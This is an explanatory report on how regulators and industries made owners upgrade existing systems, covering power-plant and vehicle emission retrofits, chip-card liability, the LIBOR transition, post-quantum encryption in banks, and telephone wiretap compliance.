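The same dispute has continued over carbon dioxide. In 2024 EPA issued standards for new gas plants and existing coal plants. Some of these standards required owners to capture and store the carbon dioxide, and a large modification to an existing coal unit triggered limits based on carbon capture. On September 14, 2026 the agency repealed most of the 2024 standards, including that trigger and the guidelines for existing plants. It also proposed to repeal all its remaining greenhouse-gas standards for power plants (EPA, 2026).

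EPA said that the technology was not available at the necessary scale and pace, and that the rules would have forced many plants to retire early. It estimated savings of up to $310 billion. The electricity companies' trade association supported repealing the capture-based standards (Lutz and Lawrence, *EPA scraps Biden power plant GHG rules, moves to eliminate other standards*, 2026). Environmental groups said the repeal would harm Americans' health (MPR News, *EPA eliminates rule that limits planet-warming greenhouse gas emissions from power plants*, 2026). The repeal applies to greenhouse gases and does not itself change New Source Review's sulphur requirements or the Acid Rain Program.

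## When have owners been made to clean up vehicles already on the road?

Cars wear out much sooner than power plants, but a strict standard for new ones can still keep old ones in use. In 1982 the economist Howard Gruenspecht estimated how far this effect, the new source bias that prolonged the lives of coal boilers, would weaken the American emission standards for 1981 cars. In his model, as Stavins sets it out, an owner scraps a broken-down car when

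P − S < R

where P is what the car would sell for in working order, S is its value as scrap and R is the cost of the repair. Suppose an old car would sell for $1,000 in working order and $100 as scrap, and needs a $950 repair. The repair would add only $900 to its value, so the owner scraps it. If a stricter standard makes new cars more expensive, some buyers turn to used cars and push up their prices. Once the old car would sell for $1,100, the repair is worth paying for and the car goes back on the road.

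Gruenspecht calculated that the standards would reduce sales of new cars by 2% to 5% over five years. For the first four years, carbon monoxide emissions would be about 1% higher than without the standards, and emissions of hydrocarbons (unburnt fuel) up to 2% higher. Nitrogen oxides, which help to form smog, would fall from the start. After six years all three pollutants would be lower, and by 1990 hydrocarbons would be 15% lower. These are results from a model, but they suggest that the perverse effect is short-lived when old units last years instead of decades. It may last longer now, because the average life of American vehicles nearly doubled in the 25 years before Stavins wrote.

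Gruenspecht also tested a $250 bounty for scrapping 15-year-old cars and found that it would cut pollution further than the standards alone. The other way to deal with old vehicles is to make somebody clean them up, which California tried with cars and later with trucks, and Germany tried with diesel cars.

### California's used cars

California's first attempt targeted gases that leak past the pistons into the crankcase, the lower part of the engine, and escape into the air. A 1963 law required the owners of most passenger cars to install a control device during 1965, in a month set by the last digit of the licence plate. At a legislative hearing in August 1964, a campaigner said that the state's pollution board had received more than 20,000 complaints about the 4 million devices then installed. Owners reported damaged engines and exorbitant bills, which the board blamed mostly on mechanics.

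The legislators reported that the devices caused problems in used cars that had not appeared in new cars designed for them. Early in 1965 the legislature suspended the requirement for used cars, citing "great concern and confusion throughout the state". Later that year it restored the requirement in a weaker form. Owners of 1955 to 1962 cars needed a device only when the car changed hands, and only in areas with an active pollution-control district.

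This record comes from the *Separate Appendix to Defendants' Supplemental Memorandum* (1971), which lawyers for the car makers compiled for a Supreme Court case, so it may leave out evidence in the devices' favour. The complaints amounted to about 0.5% of the devices, although many dissatisfied owners probably never complained. Some of the anger was about paperwork. Automotive Fleet (1965) reported that thousands of motorists had complained because they could not understand the instructions sent with their registration renewals. It also reported that the state stopped asking them for a signed statement that their car had the device.

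A rule that requires fitting a device only when a car is sold is easier to accept, because the buyer is already spending money and an owner who keeps the car pays nothing, but it works slowly. If a fifth of old cars were sold each year, and every car was equally likely to be sold, about half would have the device after three years (1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49).

California used the same approach for exhaust in the 1970s. Starting in 1972, cars from 1955 to 1965 needed a device that mainly reduced hydrocarbons. Starting in 1973, cars from 1966 to 1970, which already had factory controls for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide, needed one for nitrogen oxides. Most of the devices changed the spark timing, and others fed some exhaust back into the engine. Both methods lower the peak flame temperature, so less nitrogen oxide forms.

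The state accredited devices for the newer group only if they cut nitrogen oxides by 42%. Regulators had originally chosen 20% for small engines and 30% for larger ones, but state law required later devices to be at least as effective as the first ones certified, which had reached 42%, according to the California Code of Regulations. The actual average reduction was 24%, according to Austin and colleagues in *Vehicle Emission Control*. Bad installation, wear and owners disconnecting their devices could all have contributed to the gap.

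The law capped the installed price at $35, but owners also had to pay for any extra fuel their cars burned. According to state fact sheets that Austin and colleagues reprint, the spark-timing devices could reduce mileage by as much as 10%, and the exhaust-recirculating ones by 5%. A car that travels 10,000 miles a year at 15 miles per gallon burns 667 gallons. In the worst case, a 10% drop in mileage would add 74 gallons a year. At 50 cents a gallon, that is $37, more than the owner paid for the device.

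In 1974 California tried to speed up the programme by requiring owners of all 1966 to 1970 cars to install devices by June 1975, whether or not they sold the car. Deadlines again followed the order of licence plates. The legislature soon limited this schedule to six counties in and around Los Angeles, starting in January 1975. Before then, owners elsewhere whose plates ended in 1 to 4 would still have had to buy a device, while their neighbours with other plates would not. CARB's *Resolution 74-56* (1974) predicted "refusals to comply, widespread evasion, and device defeat efforts" if this happened. Outside the six counties, CARB cancelled the remaining deadlines and let owners who had complied early with the schedule remove their devices. It kept the rule that a car needed a device when it was sold.

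In October 1980 CARB voted to stop requiring devices on 1955 to 1965 cars that did not yet have them. Its reasons, given in *Resolution 80-55* (1980), were that few such cars were left, their owners often had low incomes, higher petrol prices had made the devices' fuel penalty worse, and suppliers were not restocking as their supplies ran low. Some witnesses wanted to keep even a small reduction in pollution, but the youngest of these cars was about fifteen years old, so a new device had little time to repay its cost. The rule for 1966 to 1970 cars lasted longer and was still in force in December 1983, according to CARB's *Resolution 83-45* (1983).

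### Filters at the Port of Oakland

California's later rule for port trucks achieved much more. It applied to drayage trucks, which carry containers short distances to and from ports and rail yards. From January 2010, the state banned those with pre-1994 engines. Owners of trucks with 1994 to 2003 engines had to fit a diesel particulate filter or buy a newer truck, and those with 2004 to 2006 engines had to do the same by 2012 or 2013. The share of Oakland's port trucks with filters rose from 2% before the rule to 99% in 2013.

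Harley (2014), in *On-Road Measurement of Emissions from Heavy-Duty Diesel Trucks*, studied how this affected the air, using a van parked on an overpass above a main road to the port. A duct drew in exhaust from the trucks passing below, and instruments analysed it at least once a second. A camera at road level filmed the licence plates, which the researchers matched to a state register listing each truck's engine and filter.

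The wind dilutes a truck's exhaust by an unknown amount before the exhaust reaches the duct, but it dilutes soot and carbon dioxide equally. Burning a kilogram of diesel produces about 3.19 kg of carbon dioxide, so multiplying the ratio of soot to carbon dioxide by 3.19 gives the soot emitted per kilogram of fuel. For example, a truck whose plume contains 0.36 grams of soot per kilogram of carbon dioxide emits about 1.15 grams of soot per kilogram of fuel. The researchers discarded overlapping plumes and those from trucks whose plates they could not read, which left 378 trucks in 2011 and 1,005 in 2013.

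Between 2009 and 2013, average emissions of black carbon, the main component of diesel soot, fell by 76% (plus or minus 22 percentage points), from 1.15 to 0.28 grams per kilogram of fuel. Nitrogen oxides fell by 53%. The researchers corrected the 2009 figures because an earlier instrument had overstated carbon dioxide by about 26%. CARB paid for the study, but other results support its conclusion that the rule greatly accelerated the improvement. At a nearby tunnel, where no such rule applied, black carbon from trucks had fallen by only 39% in the nine years to 2006.

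Retrofits produced only part of this improvement. In 2011 and 2013, the researchers measured 402 trucks with retrofitted filters and 794 with factory filters. The retrofits worked almost as well as the factory filters. Retrofitted trucks emitted 0.32 grams of black carbon per kilogram of fuel, compared with 0.26 for trucks with factory filters and 2007 to 2009 engines, and 1.11 for trucks with no filter. If all these trucks would otherwise have emitted the 2009 average, retrofits account for roughly a third of the fall in black carbon and newer trucks for the rest.

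Newer trucks account for nearly all of the fall in nitrogen oxides, which soot filters do little to reduce. Retrofitted trucks still emitted 26 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilogram of fuel, compared with 12 for trucks with 2007 to 2009 engines. At the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, owners replaced almost the entire fleet, and the average age of a truck fell from 12.7 years to 2.5 in two years.

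An owner who fitted a filter at the first deadline could use it at the port for only four years, because from January 2014 the port rule required an engine from 2007 or later. At Kubsh's prices of $8,000 to $20,000, the filter cost $2,000 to $5,000 a year, ignoring any resale value. Public grants covered some of this cost. Harley reports in *Driving Down Diesel Emissions* (2013) that the grants came from CARB, the regional air district, EPA and the port. He adds that the rule was relatively easy to enforce, because port trucks had to register and pass through checkpoints.

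Many of the filters convert nitric oxide in the exhaust into nitrogen dioxide, which helps burn off the trapped soot but irritates the lungs. Trucks with retrofitted filters emitted about seven times as much nitrogen dioxide as trucks without filters. The newest trucks, which also had a catalyst to reduce nitrogen oxides, emitted about as much as the average truck had before the rule.

The Oakland measurements show that some filters were no longer working well, but not whether the filters themselves or poor maintenance caused the failures that truckers complained about. In 2013 the dirtiest 10% of trucks produced 65% of the black carbon. Two trucks, about 0.2% of those measured, produced 7% of it. Both had factory filters, so they would have passed an inspection that checked only whether a truck had a filter, and the problem was not confined to retrofits.

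Harley also expected California's rules to increase exports of old trucks to other states and countries. People there would breathe the exhaust instead, so he suggested that governments encourage owners to scrap the oldest trucks. The fall in pollution at the port therefore overstates the global benefit.

### The truckers who had already paid

The statewide Truck and Bus rule, which CARB adopted in 2008, covered many more owners, and there was no port gate where CARB could check them. Shortly before the rule took effect in January 2010, CARB's staff reported that the recession had greatly reduced trucking. CARB delayed the first deadlines by a year and gave most fleets at least two more years to replace engines, and nobody sued.

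By October 2013, most of the 260,000 California-registered trucks subject to the rule had complied. About 20,000 still needed a filter, and nearly 15,000 of those belonged to fleets of three or fewer trucks. CARB's staff said these small firms had the least access to capital. In 2014 CARB gave them more time for their second and third trucks, and extended the deadlines for trucks that worked only in areas with cleaner air.

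This time a trucking firm that had already spent money on compliance, John R. Lawson Rock & Oil, went to court together with the California Trucking Association. For example, if a firm spends $15,000 on a filter and drives the truck 50,000 miles a year for five years, the filter costs 6 cents a mile. A competitor with an extension can charge 6 cents a mile less and earn the same profit, so it may take business from the firm that complied on time.

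CARB acknowledged that fleets that had invested could see the extensions as unfair, and it offered them concessions, including more time before they had to replace trucks with retrofitted filters. But in its economic assessment, CARB said that the changes would not affect businesses that had already complied, and gave no analysis to support this. The trial judge wrote that CARB had not made "even a cursory analysis" of the effect on those businesses, according to Courthouse News.

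In January 2018 the California Court of Appeal upheld the judgment on narrower grounds. It held that CARB had broken state laws on environmental review and rulemaking, and it voided the extensions (*John R. Lawson Rock & Oil, Inc. v. State Air Resources Board*, 2018). Heavy Duty Trucking reported that the trucking association called the decision a significant victory for itself and for compliant fleets. After the trial, CARB's chief, Richard Corey, had said that the extensions were meant to help "the little guys" and that losing them was a profound blow to small fleets and farmers (*California Court decision on diesel rule hits small fleets and farmers hard*).

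The court objected to how CARB had made the decision, and CARB might have been able to grant similar extensions if it had properly studied the effects on air quality and on firms that had complied. But the case shows how a phase-in can change the politics of a rule, because by 2014 most of the industry had already paid to comply. In 1974 CARB could satisfy drivers who had complied early by letting them remove a $35 device, but truckers could not recover the price of a filter by removing it.

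### Software and catalysts for German diesels

In Germany, the dispute was over which retrofit to use. In September 2015, the public learned that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to emit less during official tests than on the road. According to *Regulating Untaxable Externalities* (2023), the scandal led to $22 billion in payments in the largest car settlement in American history. The German motor authority ordered Volkswagen and other makers to recall cars with illegal software. Many other diesels emitted far more nitrogen oxides in normal driving than in tests, and German cities were exceeding the legal limit for nitrogen dioxide.

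One remedy was to change the engine's software, at about 100 euros a car. Another was to add a catalyst, which cost 1,500 euros or more but could remove up to 95% of the nitrogen oxides. At a summit with the government in August 2017, the car makers agreed to update the software of 5.3 million cars, including those already under recall, and they later added another million. They resisted paying for catalysts, which would cost at least 8 billion euros for 5.3 million cars, compared with about half a billion for the software.

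Umweltbundesamt's *Minderung der Stickstoffoxid-Emissionen durch Softwareupdates an Diesel-Pkw* (2025), from Germany's environment agency, estimates that the updates cut nitrogen oxides by 42% in cars built to the EU's Euro 5 standard and by 49% in early cars built to the newer Euro 6 standard. The estimates cover about 1.6 million cars and exclude those with the Volkswagen engine at the centre of the scandal. The agency based them on tests of 33 cars, only nine of them Euro 5. It also adjusted them for the weather, because it assumes the updates help less in the cold and 27% of German driving takes place below 5°C. The Euro 5 figure is less certain because most of the Euro 5 tests took place in warm conditions.

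The updates reached only about 60% of the Euro 5 cars concerned and 85% of the Euro 6 cars. In 2021 the agency had expected 86% and 90%. The effect on a whole group of cars is the share reached multiplied by the cut per car:

- Euro 5: 0.60 × 42% ≈ 25%
- Euro 6: 0.85 × 49% ≈ 42%

If the Euro 5 updates had reached as many cars as the agency expected, they would have cut that group's emissions by about 36%. The car makers could copy the software at almost no cost, but owners still had to take their cars to a workshop.

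More owners had their diesel cars updated when the update was compulsory. The environment agency says that makers completed mandatory recalls much faster than voluntary updates. *Aktueller Stand der Rückrufe und Hardware-Nachrüstungen von Dieselfahrzeugen* (2020), which the government gave parliament in February 2020, reports that makers had updated about 2.9 million of 3.2 million cars (91%) under mandatory recalls, and about 2.3 million of 3 million (77%) under voluntary updates. Some of the recalls had started earlier, which may explain part of the difference.

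Some owners may not get even a free repair unless they face a penalty for skipping it. California found that many motorists ignored recalls for faulty emission controls, although the car maker paid for the work. The state therefore refused to renew the registration of cars recalled since August 1991 until their owners had them repaired, according to CARB's *Registration Renewal to Be Held Up for Cars That are Recalled*.

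The case for catalysts depends on how much the extra reduction is worth. A software update that cuts emissions by 45% for 100 euros costs about 2 euros per percentage point. Going from 45% to 95% with a 1,500-euro catalyst costs at least another 1,400 euros, or 28 euros per point. Car makers could reasonably argue for updating software first. But catalysts may still have been a good investment in a city that still exceeded the legal limit, since an updated car emits 55% of what it did before.

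Retrofitting also faced a technical objection. In his 2013 article on American trucks, Harley considered catalysts for nitrogen oxides generally impractical to retrofit on older engines. The catalysts also need regular refills of a special fluid. But by February 2020 the German motor authority had approved six retrofit systems for cars, so at least some models could take them. Only Daimler and Volkswagen had promised to help pay, up to 3,000 euros a car. The government held talks with the trade associations for German and foreign makers, but no other company made a binding offer. The government said it had no figures of its own on how many cars had received a catalyst.

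Retrofitting had better prospects for city buses. The motor authority had approved nine systems for them, and the federal government offered to pay part of the cost. By February 2020 the government had agreed to do so for 1,687 buses, including 262 in Hamburg and 188 in Munich. A city bus company can send its vehicles to the workshop a few at a time, without having to persuade hundreds of separate owners.

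## How were payment cards, loan contracts and bank encryption changed after they were built?

A truck owner can fit a filter alone, but financial systems connect separate firms that have to change together. A bank gains little from issuing a more secure card until shops can read it, and a borrower cannot rewrite a loan without the lender's consent. American card companies responded to this problem by changing who paid for fraud, and the regulators of LIBOR, an interest rate benchmark, responded by ending its publication. Banks now face a similar problem with the encryption that protects most of what they do.

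### Chip cards in the United States

The magnetic stripe on a payment card holds the card number, the expiry date and a security code, all of which stay the same for every purchase. A criminal who hides a reader in a cash machine can copy them onto a blank card, and a shop's terminal cannot distinguish the copy from the original.

The chip in a payment card holds a secret key that never leaves the card. For each purchase, the terminal sends the chip the amount, the date and a random number. The chip uses its key to calculate a code from these and a counter that goes up every time. The bank has a matching key, so it can repeat the calculation and refuse the payment if the codes differ. A thief who records the exchange therefore gets a code that will not work for the next purchase.

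European banks adopted chips in the 2000s, but American banks and shops mostly kept the stripe, and no US law required them to change. In 2011 Visa announced a liability shift, a rule that makes whoever has not upgraded pay for the losses the upgrade would have prevented. The other large card networks followed, and the rule took effect in most shops in October 2015. Until then, the bank that issued a card had usually paid when someone used a counterfeit of it in a shop. Afterwards, the loss depended on the equipment on both sides:

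| Genuine card | Shop's terminal | Who pays for a counterfeit |
|---|---|---|
| Stripe only | Stripe only | Card issuer |
| Stripe only | Reads chips | Card issuer |
| Chip | Stripe only | Shop, through its own bank |
| Chip | Reads chips | Card issuer |

Only the third row was new, but it gave both sides a reason to upgrade. A bank that issued a chip card could pass counterfeit losses on to any shop with an old terminal. Each new chip card raised the losses such a shop could expect. If criminals used counterfeit cards to spend $1,000 a year at such a shop, and 20% of the genuine cards had chips, the shop would owe $200. At 80%, it would owe $800.

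Retailers objected to the cost, which the National Retail Federation, their trade association, put at around $30 billion. They also complained that most American banks were issuing chip cards that used a signature instead of a PIN. A chip makes a card hard to copy, but they were right that without a PIN it does little to stop a thief from using a stolen one. The retailers had a financial interest in PINs too, because debit payments with a PIN often cost them less in fees.

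Some shops also had trouble complying because, after buying a terminal, they had to wait for their payment processor to certify the software, and in 2015 there was a long queue. B&R Supermarket, a small Florida grocery company, sued the card networks in 2016. It said it had installed chip terminals but could not get them certified, and banks had charged it for 88 disputed purchases in less than five months, compared with four in the same period a year earlier. Visa then stopped banks from passing on counterfeit losses of less than $25 to shops and limited the number of claims per card. Visa and Mastercard later agreed to pay almost $200 million to settle the case.

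The networks gave petrol stations more time to put chip readers in their pumps, first until October 2017, then until October 2020, and finally until April 2021 because of the pandemic. This gave criminals several more years to copy and use magnetic stripes there. Visa explained the delay to 2020 by saying that compliant equipment was scarce and that some owners would have to replace old pumps and break up concrete. Like the boilers that had no room for pollution controls, the pumps were expensive to change because their designers had not planned for the new part.

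The rule worked well against the fraud it targeted. According to Visa, the number of American shops and other premises that accepted chip cards rose from about 392,000 in September 2015 to 3.7 million in mid-2019. In shops that had upgraded, counterfeit fraud fell by 87% between September 2015 and March 2019. That figure probably overstates the nationwide effect, since criminals could take their counterfeit cards to shops with old terminals.

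The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (2018) covers all merchants, but only for the first full year of the rule. In-person card fraud fell 21%, from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016. Remote fraud, mostly online, rose 34%, from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion, so total card fraud went up slightly. The chip plays no part in online purchases, because the customer types in the card number. Online shopping was growing anyway, which explains some of the increase. But Britain had seen a similar pattern after its own liability shift in 2005, with losses from online, telephone and mail-order card fraud roughly doubling in four years.

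### LIBOR and the contracts nobody could amend

The London Interbank Offered Rate, or LIBOR, was an estimate of what large banks would pay to borrow from one another. Each working day a panel of banks submitted their own estimates, and an administrator discarded the highest and lowest and averaged the rest. Lenders around the world tied interest rates in their contracts to LIBOR. A company might agree to pay LIBOR plus 2%, for example, so that its interest payments rose and fell with market rates.

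By 2012 regulators had discovered that traders at several banks were manipulating the submissions. The banks had also nearly stopped making the loans that the rate was meant to measure. Andrew Bailey, then head of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), said in a 2017 speech that the panel banks for one version of LIBOR had made only fifteen relevant transactions in 2016. Yet an industry committee convened by the Federal Reserve estimated that contracts with a face value of about $200 trillion depended on dollar LIBOR alone. Most were derivatives, in which the payments are much smaller than the face value.

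New contracts were fairly easy to deal with because lenders could use another benchmark. In the United States this was usually the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR), which is based on actual overnight loans backed by government bonds. Old contracts that would outlast LIBOR were harder. Many did not provide for its permanent end. Others required an agent to ask several banks for quotes, which the banks were unlikely to give, and to use the last published rate if the banks gave none.

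That last instruction would have turned a floating rate into a fixed one. Three-month dollar LIBOR was about 5.5% when the panel stopped in June 2023, so a company that owed $10 million at LIBOR plus 2% would have paid $750,000 a year until the loan ended. If market rates later fell to 3%, the company would have paid only $500,000 a year under a working benchmark. The lender would gain what the borrower lost, so whichever side expected to benefit from the fixed rate had a reason to refuse an amendment. Bonds were even harder to change, because US law generally requires every affected bondholder to agree to a change in interest payments.

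Derivatives traders solved much of the problem themselves. Their trade association, ISDA, wrote a standard amendment in 2020, and any firm that signed it changed its contracts with every other firm that had signed. If 1,000 firms all traded with one another, amending their contracts in pairs would take 499,500 agreements (1,000 × 999 ÷ 2), while the standard amendment would take 1,000 signatures.

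Congress passed the Adjustable Interest Rate (LIBOR) Act in March 2022 for contracts that their parties could not realistically amend. In contracts under US law with no workable fallback, the Act replaced LIBOR after June 30, 2023 with a rate chosen by the Federal Reserve. It disregarded clauses that relied on asking banks for quotes, and it left alone contracts that had a workable replacement. It also protected people from lawsuits for switching to the Federal Reserve's rate.

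The new rate had to leave both sides with roughly the deal they had agreed to. SOFR is normally lower than LIBOR, because a loan backed by government bonds is safer than an unsecured loan to a bank. The Act therefore added a fixed amount to SOFR based on the typical past gap between the two, which was 0.26161 percentage points for the three-month rate. If three-month SOFR was 4%, a borrower who had agreed to pay LIBOR plus 2% would now pay about 6.26%. Neither side had chosen the fixed amount, though it could favour either one at a given moment because the actual gap varied.

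American law could not repair every contract written elsewhere. The FCA instead ordered LIBOR's administrator to keep publishing some versions under a new formula, so a contract that called for the LIBOR figure on a particular screen still worked. The "synthetic" dollar LIBOR was SOFR plus the same fixed amount. The FCA barred nearly all new use of the synthetic rates and ended the last of them in September 2024.

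Some of the opposition came from American regional banks, which argued that in a crisis their borrowing costs would rise while SOFR might fall, reducing their margins on existing loans. This was a reasonable concern, and several firms offered benchmarks that included bank credit risk, but regulators worried that these also relied on markets with few transactions. More often, firms put off changing. The committee's estimate of dollar LIBOR contracts grew from $199 trillion at the end of 2016 to $223 trillion at the end of 2020, more than three years after Bailey's speech.

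Regulators could nevertheless make the end date credible, because LIBOR existed only as long as banks kept submitting estimates. Many banks wanted to stop, partly for fear of lawsuits, and the FCA had been persuading them to continue. Bailey announced that the FCA would no longer persuade or compel them after 2021. A lender who ignored this deadline would have had a contract without the rate needed to calculate interest, unlike a truck owner, whose truck still works after a missed deadline.

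Regulators postponed the end of the main dollar LIBOR rates to June 2023, which gave many old contracts time to expire. But they told American banks to stop writing new LIBOR contracts by the end of 2021, which limited how many more contracts would need changing. The final switch away from LIBOR caused no serious market disruption.

### Replacing banks' encryption

Banks cannot replace their encryption by changing one published number. When a customer logs in to a bank's website, the customer's computer and the bank's use public-key cryptography to agree on a secret key and check that the website is genuine. The usual methods depend on problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a reasonable time, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number. A powerful enough quantum computer could solve them quickly. In 2024 the US standards agency, NIST, published replacements based on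 different mathematics, known as post-quantum cryptography. Police and security agencies largely agree with companies on this change, although the two sides have long argued over access to encrypted messages.

Banks have reasons to start before such a computer exists, because an attacker can record encrypted messages now and read them later. Meghji (2026), in *Is the U.S. Banking System Ready for a Post-Quantum Future?*, argues that adversaries are already collecting financial traffic. The cryptographer Michele Mosca put the problem as an inequality. If data must stay secret for x years, the migration will take y years, and attackers will be able to break the old encryption in z years, some data will be exposed when

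x + y > z

A bank may need to protect records for ten years and take five years to migrate to new encryption. If attackers can break its current encryption within fifteen years, the bank is already late. Pratt (2026), in *For banks, post-quantum security presents huge risks*, reports that quantum computers could pose a real threat by 2029.

Banks need a long time to replace their encryption because they have old infrastructure, depend on outside suppliers and must keep operating throughout the change (Quinn, 2026, *Banks Face Multibillion-Dollar Cyber Overhaul*). Their encryption is also scattered through cash machines, payment networks, mobile apps and the secure devices that store keys, and a connection can use a new method only if both ends support it. The new digital signatures may not fit in message formats designed decades ago, because a common type of signature today takes up 64 bytes,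 while the smallest version of NIST's main replacement takes up 2,420.

The payments industry has missed easier deadlines. In 2015, its security council gave firms until June 2016 to stop using some outdated forms of web encryption, then extended the deadline by two years.

A 2024 NIST draft would discourage the most common key sizes for the old encryption methods after 2030 and disallow those methods altogether after 2035. In June 2026 President Trump signed two executive orders on quantum computing, one of which set deadlines for adopting the new encryption (Kelley, 2026, *Executive orders seek to hasten quantum computing—and guard against its use*). *Trump moves up federal quantum-encryption deadlines* (Pape, 2026) reports that the orders brought federal deadlines forward to 2030, after new research had made today's codes easier to break. The White House budget office then told agencies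 to migrate in phases and submit plans (Kelley, 2026, *OMB issues instructions for agency migration to quantum-proof encryption*).

Those instructions apply to federal agencies. Meghji argues that American banks face their hardest deadline from foreign supervisors and from SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions. A bank that cannot exchange messages through SWIFT loses much of its international business, so SWIFT has some of the leverage over banks that the FCA had over users of LIBOR. The US Treasury pressed more gently in August 2026, announcing that it would help financial firms with the transition (Geller, *Treasury to help financial firms transition to quantum-resistant encryption*, 2026).

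### The discoveries of December 2026

On December 2, 2026, three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption already in use. They said there was no "immediate and widespread threat", but the National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their migration immediately. In its guidance, the agency told them to find and remove several unapproved methods, including some that many websites use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Eight large technology companies supported the faster timetable (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

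Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI explained in a joint statement that each had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and do not affect NIST's new standards. Both companies moved up their own migrations from "several years out" to the first half of 2027. They did not name the affected methods or publish their techniques.

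Until then, a bank could defend delay by saying that a powerful quantum computer might never exist. The argument had some merit, since rushing may mean scrapping working equipment. For example, a bank that replaces $10 million of secure devices after six years of a ten-year life loses about $4 million of remaining use. But attackers now have another possible way to break the old methods. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. He said the deadlines "aren't optional" and the possibility that quantum computers "may never turn up" did not justify ignoring them.

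Even so, the NCSC kept its dates. It wants organisations to finish planning by 2028, move their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030 and complete the change by 2035. NIST (2026) called on organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their plans, starting with high-risk systems. It also described a review of existing projections as urgent, so its own dates may change.

Although the timetable did not change, British financial regulators pressed firms to prepare. On December 2, the Bank of England told lenders to migrate to post-quantum cryptography as soon as possible (PYMNTS, *Bank of England Presses Lenders to Adopt Post-Quantum Cryptography Fast*, 2026). The head of its Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, urged firms to draw up contingency plans for weaknesses in their encryption (Business Quarter, *Regulators urge banks to prepare for encryption risks*,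 2026). Quinn, citing the Financial Times, reports that lenders are preparing to spend heavily sooner than they had expected and that the total cost will run to billions of dollars.

Banks will struggle to spend this money well without knowing which methods are weak. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) inferred from the NSA's wording that the problem was probably with 256-bit elliptic curves, a widely used family of methods. He thought that RSA, another common method, might serve as a stopgap. No agency has confirmed this. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) argues that people panic when they lack solid information, and that panic makes major upgrades more expensive. But publishing the details could help attackers while most banks are still exposed.

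Migration is much easier for ordinary internet users. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protected about 70% of British internet traffic, and that people whose devices update automatically would get the improvement without doing anything. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, and said the public should not worry about their bank accounts. But the 70% figure measures traffic, so it gives little information about the older systems inside a bank.

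### What the liability shift did that a mandate would not

Governments have mainly used deadlines for encryption, whereas the card networks let each shop decide whether to upgrade. A shop could compare the price of a terminal with the fraud it expected. Suppose a terminal costs $600 and lasts five years. An electronics shop that would otherwise pay for $2,000 of counterfeit purchases a year avoids $10,000 in losses over five years by buying one. A florist with $50 of such losses a year would avoid only $250, so it can reasonably keep its old terminal. A mandate would have made both shops upgrade unless a regulator had studied florists and exempted them, and other shops would then have lobbied for the same exemption.

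The networks also needed no inspectors. A bank that received a fraud claim had a financial reason to check whether the terminal had read a chip, and it already had the transaction record that showed this. By contrast, California needed port checkpoints and a register to find trucks without filters.

The florist's choice could harm others. The shop where a criminal uses a counterfeit card pays for the fraud, but the criminal may have copied the card at another business, which pays nothing under this rule. The card networks wrote the rule themselves, and it moved losses from the banks that issued their cards to shops that had no vote on it. A legislature might have made the banks add PINs in return, or delayed the shift for shops that were waiting for certification.

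The shift also gave nobody a new reason to prevent online fraud. Shops already paid for fraud in most online purchases made without an extra identity check, and installing a chip terminal did not change that.

A similar rule would be hard to apply to encryption, because the rule depends on tracing each loss to someone who could have prevented it. With counterfeit cards, the loss usually appeared within weeks, on a statement that named the shop. But if an attacker records a bank's messages in 2026 and decrypts them in 2032, investigators may never find out which of several connected firms had failed to upgrade. Liability for harm from AI could run into the same difficulty.

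## When was resistance justified? Wiretapping and encryption

Truckers and electricity companies mostly objected to the cost of a safety requirement. When governments asked for a way into encrypted messages, technology companies objected that the requirement itself was dangerous, and many independent security researchers agreed. The police also had a serious argument, since criminals use the same phones and apps as everyone else, and investigators sometimes have a court's permission to read the messages.

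### Wiretaps on the telephone network

In the early 1990s the FBI told Congress that digital telephone networks were making wiretaps harder. Congress responded in October 1994 with the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA).

Under the U.S. Code's *Assistance capability requirements*, a telephone company must be able to pick out one customer's calls, intercept them when a court order or other lawful authority allows it, and send them to the police at another location. It must also supply call details, such as the numbers dialled. It must do all this without the customer noticing and keep other people's calls private. Police may not dictate a design or forbid a new feature. Congress excluded "information services", which covered internet providers. A company has to decrypt a customer's messages only if it supplied the encryption and holds the key.

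Congress set lighter requirements for older equipment. Under the U.S. Code's *Enforcement orders* and the sections after it, the government could pay for changes to equipment installed by January 1, 1995, and Congress authorised $500 million for this. If the government did not pay, the equipment counted as compliant until the company replaced or significantly upgraded it, much like the modification rule for old power plants. Testimony in the Federation of American Scientists' *1997 Congressional Hearings* (1997) called it "punitive" to make companies retrofit their networks with technology that nobody had developed yet.

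According to *Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2004), an audit by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, the industry first estimated the cost at $3 billion to $5 billion and the FBI at $500 million to $1 billion. By 1999 the industry had lowered its estimate to $1.3 billion. Equipment makers asked for $734 million for the necessary software and settled for about $450 million, which used up most of the fund.

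Telephone companies then received the software free, but many wanted more money before they would switch it on. The Office of the Inspector General's 2006 audit reports that two companies accepted $4.5 million to activate it on 1,825 switches (the machines that connect calls), or about $2,500 per switch. Another asked for $170 million, which the FBI considered completely unjustified. Five landline companies told the auditors that all 1,285 of their newer switches complied, but only 39% of their 4,135 older ones did. One company had upgraded all 634 of its older switches, while another had upgraded none of its 1,900. At $2,500 each, activating the software on the 2,511 older switches that did not comply would have cost about $6 million.

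The offer of payment probably contributed to the delay, because a company that upgraded at its own expense gave up its chance of being paid. In 2007 Congress took back more than $40 million of the fund, which ended the FBI's plans for further agreements, according to the Office of the Inspector General's 2008 audit. There were also obstacles other than money. In a 2005 FBI survey, companies reported that 1,530 of 3,858 switches could not deliver a proper wiretap. On 1,210 of those, the software was installed and running, but the company had not trained its staff to use it or, for some other reason, had not made it available to police.

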